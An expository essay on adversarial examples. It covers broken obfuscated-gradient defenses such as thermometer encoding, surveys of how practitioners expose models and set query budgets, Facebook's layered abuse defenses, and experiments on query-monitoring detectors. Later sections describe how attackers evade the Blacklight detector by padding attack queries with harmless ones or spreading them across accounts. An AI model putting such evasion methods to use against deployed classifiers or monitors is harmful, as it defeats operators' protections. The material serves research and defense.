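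Academic datasets are the right place to test defenses, even if researchers otherwise seem to use them only because they can't get anything better. The ICLR defenses show why. Researchers claimed high accuracy against white-box attackers for all nine, but Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defense spoils the gradient that an attack like PGD follows, without removing the underlying weakness.

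One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds every threshold from 0.1 up to 0.6. Raising the brightness to 0.67 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising it from 0.69 to 0.71, a change well within the usual limit of about 0.031, adds a seventh 1, which might change the network's answer.

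Buckman and colleagues, who proposed thermometer encoding, built a special attack to test it because they knew plain PGD wouldn't work. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy against that attack. Athalye and colleagues used a simpler method. They computed the network's output with the real encoding but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth slope when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50% under the same perturbation limit, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

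The trick is even simpler for defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$, which may not exist. Since a cleaned image is close to the original, $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat the cleaning as if it had no effect on the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

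The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. For defenses that rely on randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. This defeated a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image, although the defense's inventors had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible.

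| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a second neural network | 46% | 9% |

The rows come from different datasets, so they can't be ranked against each other. The new attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially. The two defenses that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients held up. They were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it with much weaker claims.

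Each of the original papers claimed security against an attacker with full access to the network, and Athalye and colleagues tested that claim without making the attacker any stronger. They left out a defense that claimed only black-box security. It is therefore only half right to describe their result as a victory for assuming a very strong attacker, as people sometimes do.

### Why one attack is enough

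Researchers who propose a defense typically claim that no attack within certain limits can push accuracy below some figure. Testing can disprove this claim with one successful attack but can't prove it, because a better attack than those tried may exist. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy under the strongest attack within those limits.

For the same reason, a test should combine its attacks image by image. Suppose a test has four images. One attack fools the network on the first two, and another fools it on the second and third. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both will fool the network on three images, which leaves 25%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure. They also want every defense to face an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defense.

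A laboratory suits adversarial-example research much better than a live product does. If an attack on a live phishing filter fails, the classifier may have resisted it, or a blocklist may have caught the page first. A good blocklist could therefore make a worthless defense look effective for years. To test the defense itself, researchers have to isolate it and attack it with full knowledge of how it works. A public dataset lets others repeat the attack.

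Laboratory tests can also reveal an error before anyone finds the attack that proves it. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples computed on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack only reduced it to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model shouldn't do worse than one without it, so the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

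### Strict on defenses, lenient on attacks

The history of broken defenses has made reviewers suspicious of new ones, and Eykholt and colleagues think the suspicion has gone too far. They say reviewers expect a defense to withstand every known and future attack, and often suspect the testing was insufficient even with no particular attack in mind. Researchers can't run many new experiments in the short time allowed for review, so reviewers reject the paper and fewer people work on defenses. Attack papers get through review more easily because reviewers rarely ask how the attacker would get the access the paper assumes. Eykholt and colleagues' main example is the attack on hospital access logs.

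If reviewers don't ask how an attacker would reach the model, researchers have another reason to use academic datasets, because they can publish an attack without a real system. A defense would also have to hold against an attacker who is already past all the other protections, so researchers would get little credit for monitoring or query limits. Eykholt and colleagues looked at the 31 defenses against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source testing library, and all of them either filter inputs or try to make the model itself more robust.

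The evidence for a double standard is suggestive at best. In 2023, two of the four conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues had surveyed accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defenses against them. But without knowing how many of each kind the conferences received, we can't tell whether reviewers preferred attacks or researchers submitted more of them. Attacks are probably easier to produce, since they only need to work once.

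Eykholt and colleagues also describe two defense papers that reviewers rejected at ICLR 2020. A reviewer called the first defense a clever version of gradient masking, the broader term for defenses that leave an attacker without a useful gradient, and said it only made attacks harder to design. The reviewer had no working attack, but the complaint was about discrete operations, and thermometer encoding, which also uses them, had failed in this way two years earlier. Given that history, the suspicion seems reasonable, though it was unproven. The second rejection is harder to defend. A reviewer asked for an adaptive attack, and the researchers replied that they had already run one and asked how to design a better one, but got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defense worked.

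Athalye and colleagues would reply that the standards differ because an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Eykholt and colleagues agree that this is hard to show, but answer that an unrealistic threat model makes it much harder. They also agree that conferences shouldn't publicize false promises of security. But they point to AI-Guardian, a published defense that had flaws and improved afterward because its designers worked with the people testing it. A reviewer who had demanded perfection would have prevented that improvement.

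Apruzzese and colleagues had a similar argument with one of their reviewers and published it. They consider it unfair to reject a defense just because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge, since such attackers are common. The reviewer thought it reasonable to design a defense for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to design one that fails as soon as the attacker learns how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues called this observation legitimate. The distinction is a good one, and it would let a reviewer accept query limits while rejecting thermometer encoding.

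Much of the remaining dispute is about a claim by Athalye and colleagues that it is not meaningful to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand attack iterations. They reason that a network doesn't become safer because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is clearly true for attackers who have their own copy of the network. It is much less true if every iteration is a query to someone else's service, because the service can count queries and close the account. The claim is good advice for testing a model, but Eykholt and colleagues have a fair complaint when people apply it to a whole system.

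Eykholt and colleagues, however, overstate what the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues asks for. They describe its threat model as direct and unrestricted access to the model. Athalye and colleagues tested defenses that way because the defenses claimed to withstand it. For a threat model to be convincing, they require only that the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to send queries. The parameters can stay secret. The phisher in the earlier example has less access than even this minimum.

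### A worst case is not a forecast

When a study finds that a network keeps 47% accuracy under attack, the attacker has full access to the network, feeds inputs straight to it, and changes each pixel by no more than a set limit. An operator can't conclude from this result that attackers will succeed 53% of the time in practice. Risk also depends on how often anyone attacks and how much damage a successful attack does.

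Suppose two companies use the same network, and a study finds that an attacker with full access to it succeeds half the time. The first company faces 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs it $10. The second faces one attempt every ten years, and a success would cost it $1 million. If all the attackers had full access, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year for the first company and $50,000 a year for the second, although the study's result is the same for both. If the attackers don't have full access, the 50% success rate is wrong, and neither company can tell from the study by how much.

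Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies, which have to pay for security tests, to deal with more common threats first. They add that a defense against a damaging attack may be a waste of money if the attack is unlikely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* similarly calls gradient-based attacks a powerful research tool, but judges that most defenses against them are expensive and bring little return in network intrusion detection.

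Operators cannot safely ignore worst-case results. Grosse and colleagues found that research often assumes too capable an attacker, but that all the threat models they examined apply to some real uses of AI. Attackers with limited knowledge are also sometimes nearly as effective as those with full knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a study of attacks on the privacy of training data in which the gap between the two was much smaller than earlier estimates. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, the gap depended heavily on the substitute model, so no single correction can turn a white-box figure into a realistic one.

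The figure can also understate the risk, because the limit on pixel changes rules out crude methods such as blurring a logo. A real attacker could therefore succeed more often than attacks do in the laboratory.

Researchers can make laboratory results more useful to operators by testing against several attackers instead of one. The FlowLens paper presents a system that can recognize which websites people visit from their network traffic. The paper first tests the system against attackers who don't know it exists, and those attackers fail. It then gives the attackers more knowledge and more ability to interfere. Papers seldom report failed attacks, but an operator whose attackers know very little would learn more from the first test than the last.

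## What do practitioners report about access, attacks and defences?

How much an attacker can learn about a model depends largely on what its operator lets outsiders access. Grosse and colleagues asked about this access in an anonymous survey of 271 people who work with AI, which ran from April to July 2023. Each respondent reported, for one project, whether a third party could see the training data, submit inputs to the model, see its outputs, or obtain its parameters.

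| What outsiders can reach | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Inputs only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| At least one answer missing | 25.1% |

The standard laboratory study assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and can submit an altered input. Grosse and colleagues found that both conditions held for 4.1% of respondents (11 people). When they dropped the condition about parameters, which leaves a black-box attacker, the share rose to 34.6%.

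At one point Grosse and colleagues describe the 4.1% as vulnerable to white-box evasion. Their data don't establish this, because nobody attacked these models. The survey shows only that an attacker would have what they need to attempt such an attack.

The 4.1% may also understate what attackers can do without direct access to the parameters. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tune a model that someone else trained, which means training it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and compute adversarial examples with full knowledge of the model that the target was built from. How well those examples transfer to the target depends on how much the fine-tuning changed, and the survey has no data on that.

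In the 7.4% of cases where outsiders can submit inputs but see no outputs, an attacker can't use queries to improve an attack. The attacker can only try a transfer attack and may never learn whether it worked. Grosse and colleagues want more research on such cases, especially on transfer between models trained on different data, since an outsider seldom has the operator's data.

In their survey, Grosse and colleagues counted a company's employees and clients as insiders rather than third parties. A phisher who subscribes to a phishing filter to test pages against it would therefore count as an insider, as would a criminal who buys a malware scanner. A respondent could truthfully report that no third party can query the model, even if anyone can buy access to it. The questionnaire offered the answer "under access control", which would suit such products, but the published access patterns distinguish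 only between third-party access and none.

### Query budgets in practice and in papers

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could make in total while the model is available. They compared the answers with the number of queries required by 11 published black-box evasion attacks. For each attack, they used the lowest count recorded in an earlier comparison of attacks.

| Queries | Respondents who permit this many | Attacks that need this many |
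|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most operators who allow queries allow either very few or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks need a moderate number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research papers assume impractical query budgets. However, the eight attacks in the middle range matter to more than the 4.8% of projects in the same row of the table. An attack that needs 500 queries works within any budget of 500 or more, and an unlimited budget is large enough for all 11 attacks.

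The useful figure is the share of projects whose budget $B$ is at least as large as the number of queries $q$ that an attack needs, or $P(B \geq q)$. It comes from adding up the rows from the bottom of the table:

| Queries the attack needs | Projects with a large enough budget |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 28.9% to 44.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24.1% to 28.9% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16.7% to 24.1% |
| Over 100,000 | 15.6% to 16.7% |

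The results are ranges because the survey grouped its answers. An attack that needs 60 queries is feasible against an operator that allows 90 but not against one that allows 50, yet both operators are in the row for under 100. Grosse and colleagues do the same calculation for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries and get the same range, apart from rounding.

The eight attacks in the middle range therefore fit the query budgets of at least 24.1% of the projects, about five times the share that the row-by-row reading gives. Middle-sized budgets are rare, though, which matters to someone trying to improve an attack. Cutting an attack from 900 queries to 150 would make it fit at most another 4.8% of projects, whereas cutting it from 150 to a handful could add another 15.5% or more. This is a good reason to follow Grosse and colleagues' advice to aim for fewer than 100 queries. They add that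 an operator can easily introduce a limit, so an attack that depends on unlimited queries may not stay practical for long.

These shares are based only on the query budget. Some of the projects don't show their outputs to outsiders, so query-based attacks on them are impossible whatever the budget. Operators who set no query limit may still monitor for suspicious queries.

The "none" row is uncertain because the printed questionnaire has no such answer, and its lowest option is "fewer than 10". Elsewhere in the paper, Grosse and colleagues mention three groups of respondents who allow fewer than 10 queries, and these groups alone make up 26.3% of the sample. The row for under 100 holds only 15.5%, so many of the people in the "none" row must have chosen "fewer than 10". A transfer attack can succeed with one query, although nine are rarely enough to search for an adversarial example.

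The comparison with published attacks also overstates what an attacker can do, because attack papers usually count the queries needed for a single adversarial example, while the survey asked about the model's whole lifetime. If each example takes 500 queries, a lifetime budget of 1,000 is enough for only two. An attacker can get around this by opening several accounts, or by using the queries to copy the model and then attacking the copy in private. But copying tends to take more queries. In 26 of 40 papers on model stealing that Grosse and colleagues took from another review, the attack needed more than 1,000.

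### How solid are the percentages?

A quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the four questions about access. If we leave them out, the share of projects where outsiders can access only inputs and outputs rises from 32.8% to 43.8%, and the share with no access rises from 25.1% to 33.5%. The higher figures are right only if the people who skipped a question resemble those who didn't. Someone might skip a question because the answer is confidential or because they don't know it, and the second reason seems more likely in a large company where other teams run the finished product.

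Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points. That would be right for a random sample, but they found their respondents through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups, including one for people who work on machine-learning security. They didn't pay respondents, which probably favored people interested in the subject. Three-quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The sample resembles that of a large industry survey in age, education and gender, but this is weak evidence that it resembles the industry in how companies expose their models.

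Only 51.7% of the respondents worked on models already in production. Others were still preparing a model for release or deciding what to use one for, so part of the "no access" group may have had nothing for outsiders to reach yet. The questionnaire also asked people with several projects to pick one, "for example your favorite", so the percentages describe one project per person, which may not be the one an attacker would target.

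The figures also aren't fully consistent. On one question, 48.1% of respondents reported that outsiders couldn't query the model, yet only 36.5% are in the "none" row for queries. The access patterns that include both inputs and outputs add up to 39.0%, while the paper gives 34.6% for black-box evasion. Rough answers may explain some of this, since the instructions allowed educated guesses on the number of queries. I would read the results only as "a few percent" for white-box access and "about a third" for black-box access.

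A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias that comes from self-reporting. Respondents can report only the access routes they know about, and an attacker may find others, so Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher. The researchers also didn't ask whether products hide their confidence scores, because test respondents convinced them that the question was too specific. We therefore can't tell how much outsiders learn from an output, or how many of the black-box cases would allow a score-based attack.

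The survey is now three years old, and it excluded people who only use a product such as ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with outside assessments of the leading AI companies, reports that third parties can often only submit inputs and read outputs, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion. If an invited auditor gets no more than that, the developer is unlikely to give a stranger the model's parameters. But this evidence covers only a few large developers, so it can't replace the 2023 percentages.

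The survey also found that more than half of the respondents work with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, while a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. A defense developed on photographs may therefore need rethinking for a table with 50 columns. Only 11% of respondents had applications that weren't time-critical at all, and 35.8% needed answers in real time, so they couldn't use defenses that take several seconds to check each input.

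### What practitioners know about the attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Microsoft researchers Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organizations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees, how they protected their machine-learning models. At each organization they interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who in small organizations were sometimes the same person. Only five organizations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the field that covers evasion and other attacks on models. Of the 25 that answered a question about protection, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems and lacked the tools to do so.

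Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt the organization most. Ten answers named poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six named model stealing. Two named adversarial examples, and none named physical ones, such as altered road signs. The researchers suggest that nobody named physical ones because none of the organizations made things like cars or drones. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations had one vote, and the introduction gives the number without suitable tools as 25 of 28.

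Many security analysts in this sample assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial manipulation. The researchers attribute this to analysts' experience with ordinary software, where they expect a large company to have tested a library before releasing it. The sample should have been better informed than most, since ten of the organizations were in cybersecurity, 22 of the 28 were in fields that the researchers considered security-sensitive, and none were startups.

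Later studies found somewhat more knowledge, but they measured it differently. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, 40 of whom reported knowing about adversarial machine learning. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, nearly half of whom had not heard of it. "Working knowledge", self-reported knowledge and having heard of something are different standards, so we can't tell from these numbers whether awareness rose between 2020 and 2023.

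How the researchers recruited participants also affects the comparison. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in an online community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, who already know about the subject. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or saw no relevance to their work. Mink and colleagues recruited on the freelancing site Upwork, paid participants $89 for a 90-minute interview, and did not mention security in the job advertisement. This avoids attracting enthusiasts, but freelancers there tend to be young and may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees do.

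The interviews help explain the lack of knowledge. Participants learned what their projects, clients and degrees required, which rarely included adversarial machine learning. Compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the subject in university courses, but none of them could describe a defense concretely. Research papers were the main detailed source, but one participant estimated that only one in ten of the practitioners they knew could read them.

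The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures), while a machine learning background made no significant difference (p = 0.101 and 0.056). This fits what Mink and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six of these tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

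The study also does not support the comparison between industry and academia that its title suggests, because the two groups answered different questions. The academic group was 15 students, mostly from information security, who tried two puzzles, one about training a text classifier and one about poisoning a chatbot, and answered questions about puzzles as a way of learning. After the puzzles, their answers showed more recognition that machine learning and security are connected. This is useful for teachers but is not evidence about evasion in industry.

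### The attacks they have seen

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) reported that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Quoted alone, this figure would give a poor idea of how common adversarial examples are. Grosse and colleagues asked for a short description of each case and sorted the replies:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
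| A data breach or privacy leak | 6 |
| Another attack with no direct link to machine learning | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

One of the evasion cases involved job seekers who sent in spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. That leaves one fairly clear case of evasion among 139 people, up to 35 of whom may have been academics with no industry experience.

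Another case came up in an answer about membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. The respondent had watched users try out comments to learn which ones set off the company's spam and abuse filters, and then share what they found. This was plainly evasion by trial and error. People may therefore see evasion without recognizing it by that name, and a survey that asks about "attacks on AI" will miss some of it.

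Experience varies greatly by field. A data scientist in defense intelligence, interviewed by Mink and colleagues, said their team sees such attacks all the time and that even the companies supplying its data have to be told the threat is real. None of the other 20 participants reported anything similar. Five of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but a vulnerability doesn't imply an attack.

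The low counts are less reassuring given that none of the 21 people interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for adversarial attacks, and several didn't monitor them at all. Those who did monitor mostly tracked accuracy or waited for customers to complain. This might reveal a poisoned model, because its overall performance drops, but a single phishing page that slips past a filter would hardly change the accuracy.

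### Why so few have defenses

Only one participant in those interviews had a defense against adversarial attacks, and only one tested models for weaknesses to such attacks before release. Others tried to break their models, and one offered colleagues a treat if they succeeded. They used inputs such as negative numbers and very long sentences, which are good tests for ordinary faults but are unlikely to find an input optimized against the model.

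Often nobody was responsible for defending against attacks. Separate teams collected the data, trained the model and handled security, and several participants assumed that another team was dealing with attacks. One said this was the security programmer's problem, and another that it was the job of the security or IT staff. Kumar and colleagues had found companies passing the responsibility to the cloud provider whose machine-learning service they rented.

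Cost was another reason. The participant from defense intelligence estimated that a company would need three or four experts, at a total of millions of dollars a year. Others had no time in their project schedules. Many defenses also lower a model's accuracy on normal inputs, and a participant who made economic forecasts said a bank would find this unacceptable because lower accuracy would cost it money. About two-thirds of the 12 professionals in the 2026 study also expected security measures to affect accuracy more than anything else.

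Finally, none of the interview participants knew of a tool for defending models, though several existed. Many wanted defenses built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used, and one said that a mention in TensorFlow would also raise awareness. This is harder than it sounds, because a library that included thermometer encoding in 2018 would have given its users false confidence.

The 2022 survey seems to show more protection because it counted up to seven measures per organization, but these included documentation and incident-response plans. Organizations had more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), expected one (p = 0.013) or had used machine learning for longer (p = 0.004). Company size made no significant difference. Adding protection after a circumvention, or when expecting one, seems sensible, but these results don't show how many organizations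 could withstand an adversarial example.

### Ignorance or sound priorities?

About half of the respondents in the 2022 survey thought an attack on their AI systems was unlikely or very unlikely in the following year, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. Researchers tend to see such figures as a sign that practitioners don't understand the danger. A security manager might reply that practitioners understand their own business well enough and have worse problems. One analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threat and that adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic".

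The reasons people gave in 2022 lend the security manager fair support. Among those who explained why evasion was irrelevant to them, 11 said an attacker couldn't access the input data, ten pointed to how they used the model, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. One respondent worked with podcast audio stored by several distributors, so an attacker would have had to corrupt copies at more than one of them. These are the right kinds of reasons, and many respondents reported lack of access again in 2023. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees forecast sales, house prices or government finances. It is hard to see who would craft an adversarial example against an internal sales forecast, so a company that spends nothing on preventing it has probably made the right choice.

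Other answers are clearly mistaken. Five people in the 2022 survey dismissed evasion attacks by citing their training data, which these attacks never touch. One interviewed engineer worked for a company that offered its models through a public interface. An attacker could have submitted adversarial examples there like any customer, but the engineer believed that only someone who had broken deep into the company's systems could use them. Another participant worked at a bank whose clients could query its models. An attack by a client would arrive as ordinary queries, but the participant was confident that the security team would stop an attack before it reached the models.

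In the 2022 survey, the 40 people who reported knowing about adversarial machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than the other 99 did. They were not significantly more worried about an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, so their concern wasn't just general nervousness. But they were no more likely than the others to have experienced an attack, and Grosse and colleagues point out that knowing about a threat may make people worry, or worrying may lead them to read about it.

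I think both are true, of different people, and that some are right by luck. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between how much respondents knew about security and how much access outsiders had to their models. With 56 tests and a strict threshold, they could have missed a modest link. Still, companies seem to decide who can reach a model mostly for business reasons. A company whose model is closed today is safe from most evasion attacks whether or not anyone there has heard of them. If it later sells access, nobody may think to reconsider the risk, and it will be in the same position as the engineer with the public interface.

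A survey that measures only concern can't separate the two explanations, because both can produce the same total. Suppose 110 of 200 practitioners are unconcerned, and outsiders can profitably attack the models of half of the 200. If 20 of the unconcerned have models that can be profitably attacked and 90 don't, most of the unconcern is justified. If the split is 55 and 55, practitioners' concern is unrelated to their actual risk.

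To tell these cases apart, someone other than the practitioner would have to judge how exposed each model is. Without knowing the practitioner's answers, a tester could check what an outsider can submit and see, how many queries the operator allows, and what an attacker would gain. Researchers could then give a randomly chosen half of the practitioners a short explanation of evasion and see whose concern rose. If concern rose mainly among people with exposed models, lack of knowledge had kept it low, but if it rose just as much among people with closed models, the explanation had merely alarmed them. The interviews by Mink and colleagues included such an explanation, but no comparison group. Even with the explanation, several participants misunderstood the attacks until they had discussed them in detail, so the experiment would need a good explanation.

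A rough version of the comparison may be possible with existing data. The 2023 questionnaire asked the same people about outsiders' access and, on a scale from 1 to 100, about the risk of an attack within the next 12 months. The published tests compare access with knowledge, company size and similar factors, but not with expected risk. The comparison might not work, because the researchers judged that the answers to a neighboring question on the same scale, about whether respondents would notice an attack, held too little information to analyze. Those answers spread widely around an average of 50.

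## Why can an attack that defeats a model fail against the system around it?

In a laboratory test, an attack succeeds once the model gives a wrong answer. Someone attacking a product must also get the altered input to the model, work out the alteration without being noticed, and produce a file, message or object that still does its job. The attack can fail at any of these points, even if the model has no resistance to it.

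Suppose an altered post fools a content classifier 95% of the time, but only 4% of the attacker's posts reach it. About 3.8% of attempts then succeed. The operator could cut this to about 2% by hardening the classifier until altered posts fool it only half the time, or by halving the share of posts that reach it. The second option may well be cheaper, but a study of the classifier alone would show no improvement.

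### Four layers at Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook has to get past four layers of defense. Researchers, by contrast, usually picture a spam filter as one classifier whose decision the poster learns at once.

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is performing the action |
| Access | Whether the account is genuine and obtained its permissions legitimately |
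| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules |

Researchers tend to attack classifiers in the application layer. An attack might need 500 posts to find a version of an image that such a classifier accepts. A script that sends them all within a minute fails at the automation layer. At a more human pace of one post every ten minutes, the attack takes three and a half days. During that time, the account does little but upload variants of one image, the kind of behavior the activity layer is designed to detect.

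The spammer also learns little from each attempt. When a post disappears, the spammer typically can't tell which layer caught it. A separate step chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or wait and see, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the result isn't instantaneous either. All this makes a decision-based attack harder, because it treats every response as information about the classifier's decision boundary. If Facebook blocked a post because the account looked fake, an attacker who assumes the image was the reason will change pixels that had nothing to do with the block.

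One layer's output can also affect how another layer treats an account. An account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block, may get a stricter limit on how fast it can act. Apruzzese and colleagues say that few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom, but they give no count, so the 4% in the example above is only an illustration.

The early layers miss a fair amount of abuse. Simple rules, such as a limit on how often a user can do something, take effect only after an account has crossed the limit, and operators set them cautiously to avoid blocking ordinary users. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that Facebook built for accounts that had slipped past its other defenses. It uses more than 20,000 features per account, many of them about the account's friends and their friends. A spammer controls how many friend requests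 an account sends, but not how many its friends send. Trying to befriend many genuine users to look normal doesn't help much, because many of them will decline, and a large number of rejected requests is easy to spot.

Xu and colleagues estimate that this classifier reduced the number of abusive accounts on the network by about 27%. It had run for more than two years, and they saw no sign in their evaluation that attackers had adapted to it. Such evidence from a working system is rare, although only Facebook could check it. About 73 of every 100 abusive accounts that the older defenses had missed still remained, but the design is a good example of a useful extra layer. Altering an image's pixels does not change how the account's friends behave, so the attacker has a second, unrelated problem to solve.

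### Watching for an attack in progress

Query-based attacks tend to send many slightly altered copies of the same image. Ordinary customers seldom do this, so an operator can look for the pattern without knowing whether any single image would fool the model. Login pages have long locked accounts after several wrong passwords in the same way, although no single wrong password proves an attack.

Eykholt and colleagues measured how easy the attacks are to detect. They trained two versions of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They attacked both with PGD and with the Square attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. An existing detector, Blacklight, monitored the queries. It turns each query into a set of short codes called hashes and raises an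 alarm when they match the hashes of an earlier query. In this experiment, it stored the hashes of the last 50 queries. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of network and attack, and counted a trial as a success for the attacker if the network gave a wrong label before Blacklight raised an alarm.

| Network | Attack | Average rounds to succeed without a detector | Attacks caught by the detector, out of 100 |
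|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 2.2 | 59 |
| Ordinary | Square | 10.8 | 76 |
| Adversarially trained | PGD | 6.9 | 93 |
| Adversarially trained | Square | 15.3 | 87 |

A round is one call to the attack software, which may send several queries, and the detector compared only the result of each round. The first round has no earlier result to match, so the detector always misses an attack that succeeds immediately. PGD often succeeded in the first round against the ordinary network. It usually needed more rounds against the hardened network, and the detector typically raised the alarm in the second. Hardening the model and monitoring the queries therefore work better together than either does alone, which a test of the model alone can't show. Even a crude detector that only checked whether two images differed by less than 8/255 at every pixel caught 94 of the PGD attacks and 76 of the Square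 attacks on the hardened network.

Without a detector, every attack eventually succeeded, even though the hardened network still labeled 52% of images correctly under PGD in a separate standard test with the same limit on pixel changes. The extra rounds probably explain the difference, either because they gave the attack more tries or because the changes added up to more than the limit. If the changes exceeded the limit, the trials aren't directly comparable with the standard test.

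### Harmless queries and private copies

An attacker who suspects monitoring can hide the attack queries among harmless ones. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against the hardened network by sending unrelated CIFAR-10 images between attack rounds.

| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | PGD attacks caught | Square attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 7 | 86 | 84 |
| 15 | 80 | 81 |
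| 35 | 75 | 67 |

The detector's memory is limited, so each harmless query takes up a place that an attack query could have filled. With seven harmless rounds between attack rounds, the memory holds about six earlier attack rounds. With 35, it holds only one, which probably gives the detector fewer chances to find a match. With 50 or more, the previous attack round has dropped out of the memory before the next one arrives.

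Eykholt and colleagues state that the attacker succeeds almost every time with more than 35 harmless rounds. This is plausible for 50 or more rounds, but their published results stop at 35, where the attacker won only about a quarter of the trials. These figures are slightly uncertain because the outcomes for the Square attack at 35 rounds add up to 90 trials instead of 100, and a false alarm counted as a win for the attacker.

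Hiding attack queries among harmless ones is slow. The Square attack needed about 72 queries on average to fool the hardened network. If the detector compared every query, the attacker would have to put 50 harmless queries into each of the 71 gaps between attack queries. That is about 3,550 harmless queries, far more than many operators in the 2023 survey allow. The attacker also has to guess how long the detector's memory is. If the guess is too low, the alarm goes off, and the operator can close the account or tighten the limits.

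An attacker can do better by opening more accounts. If the detector keeps a separate memory for each customer, an attacker who sends one query from each of 72 accounts never produces a match. The operator can respond by comparing queries across all customers, but the memory then has to be much larger. At 1,000 queries a minute, a shared memory of 50 queries would cover only three seconds.

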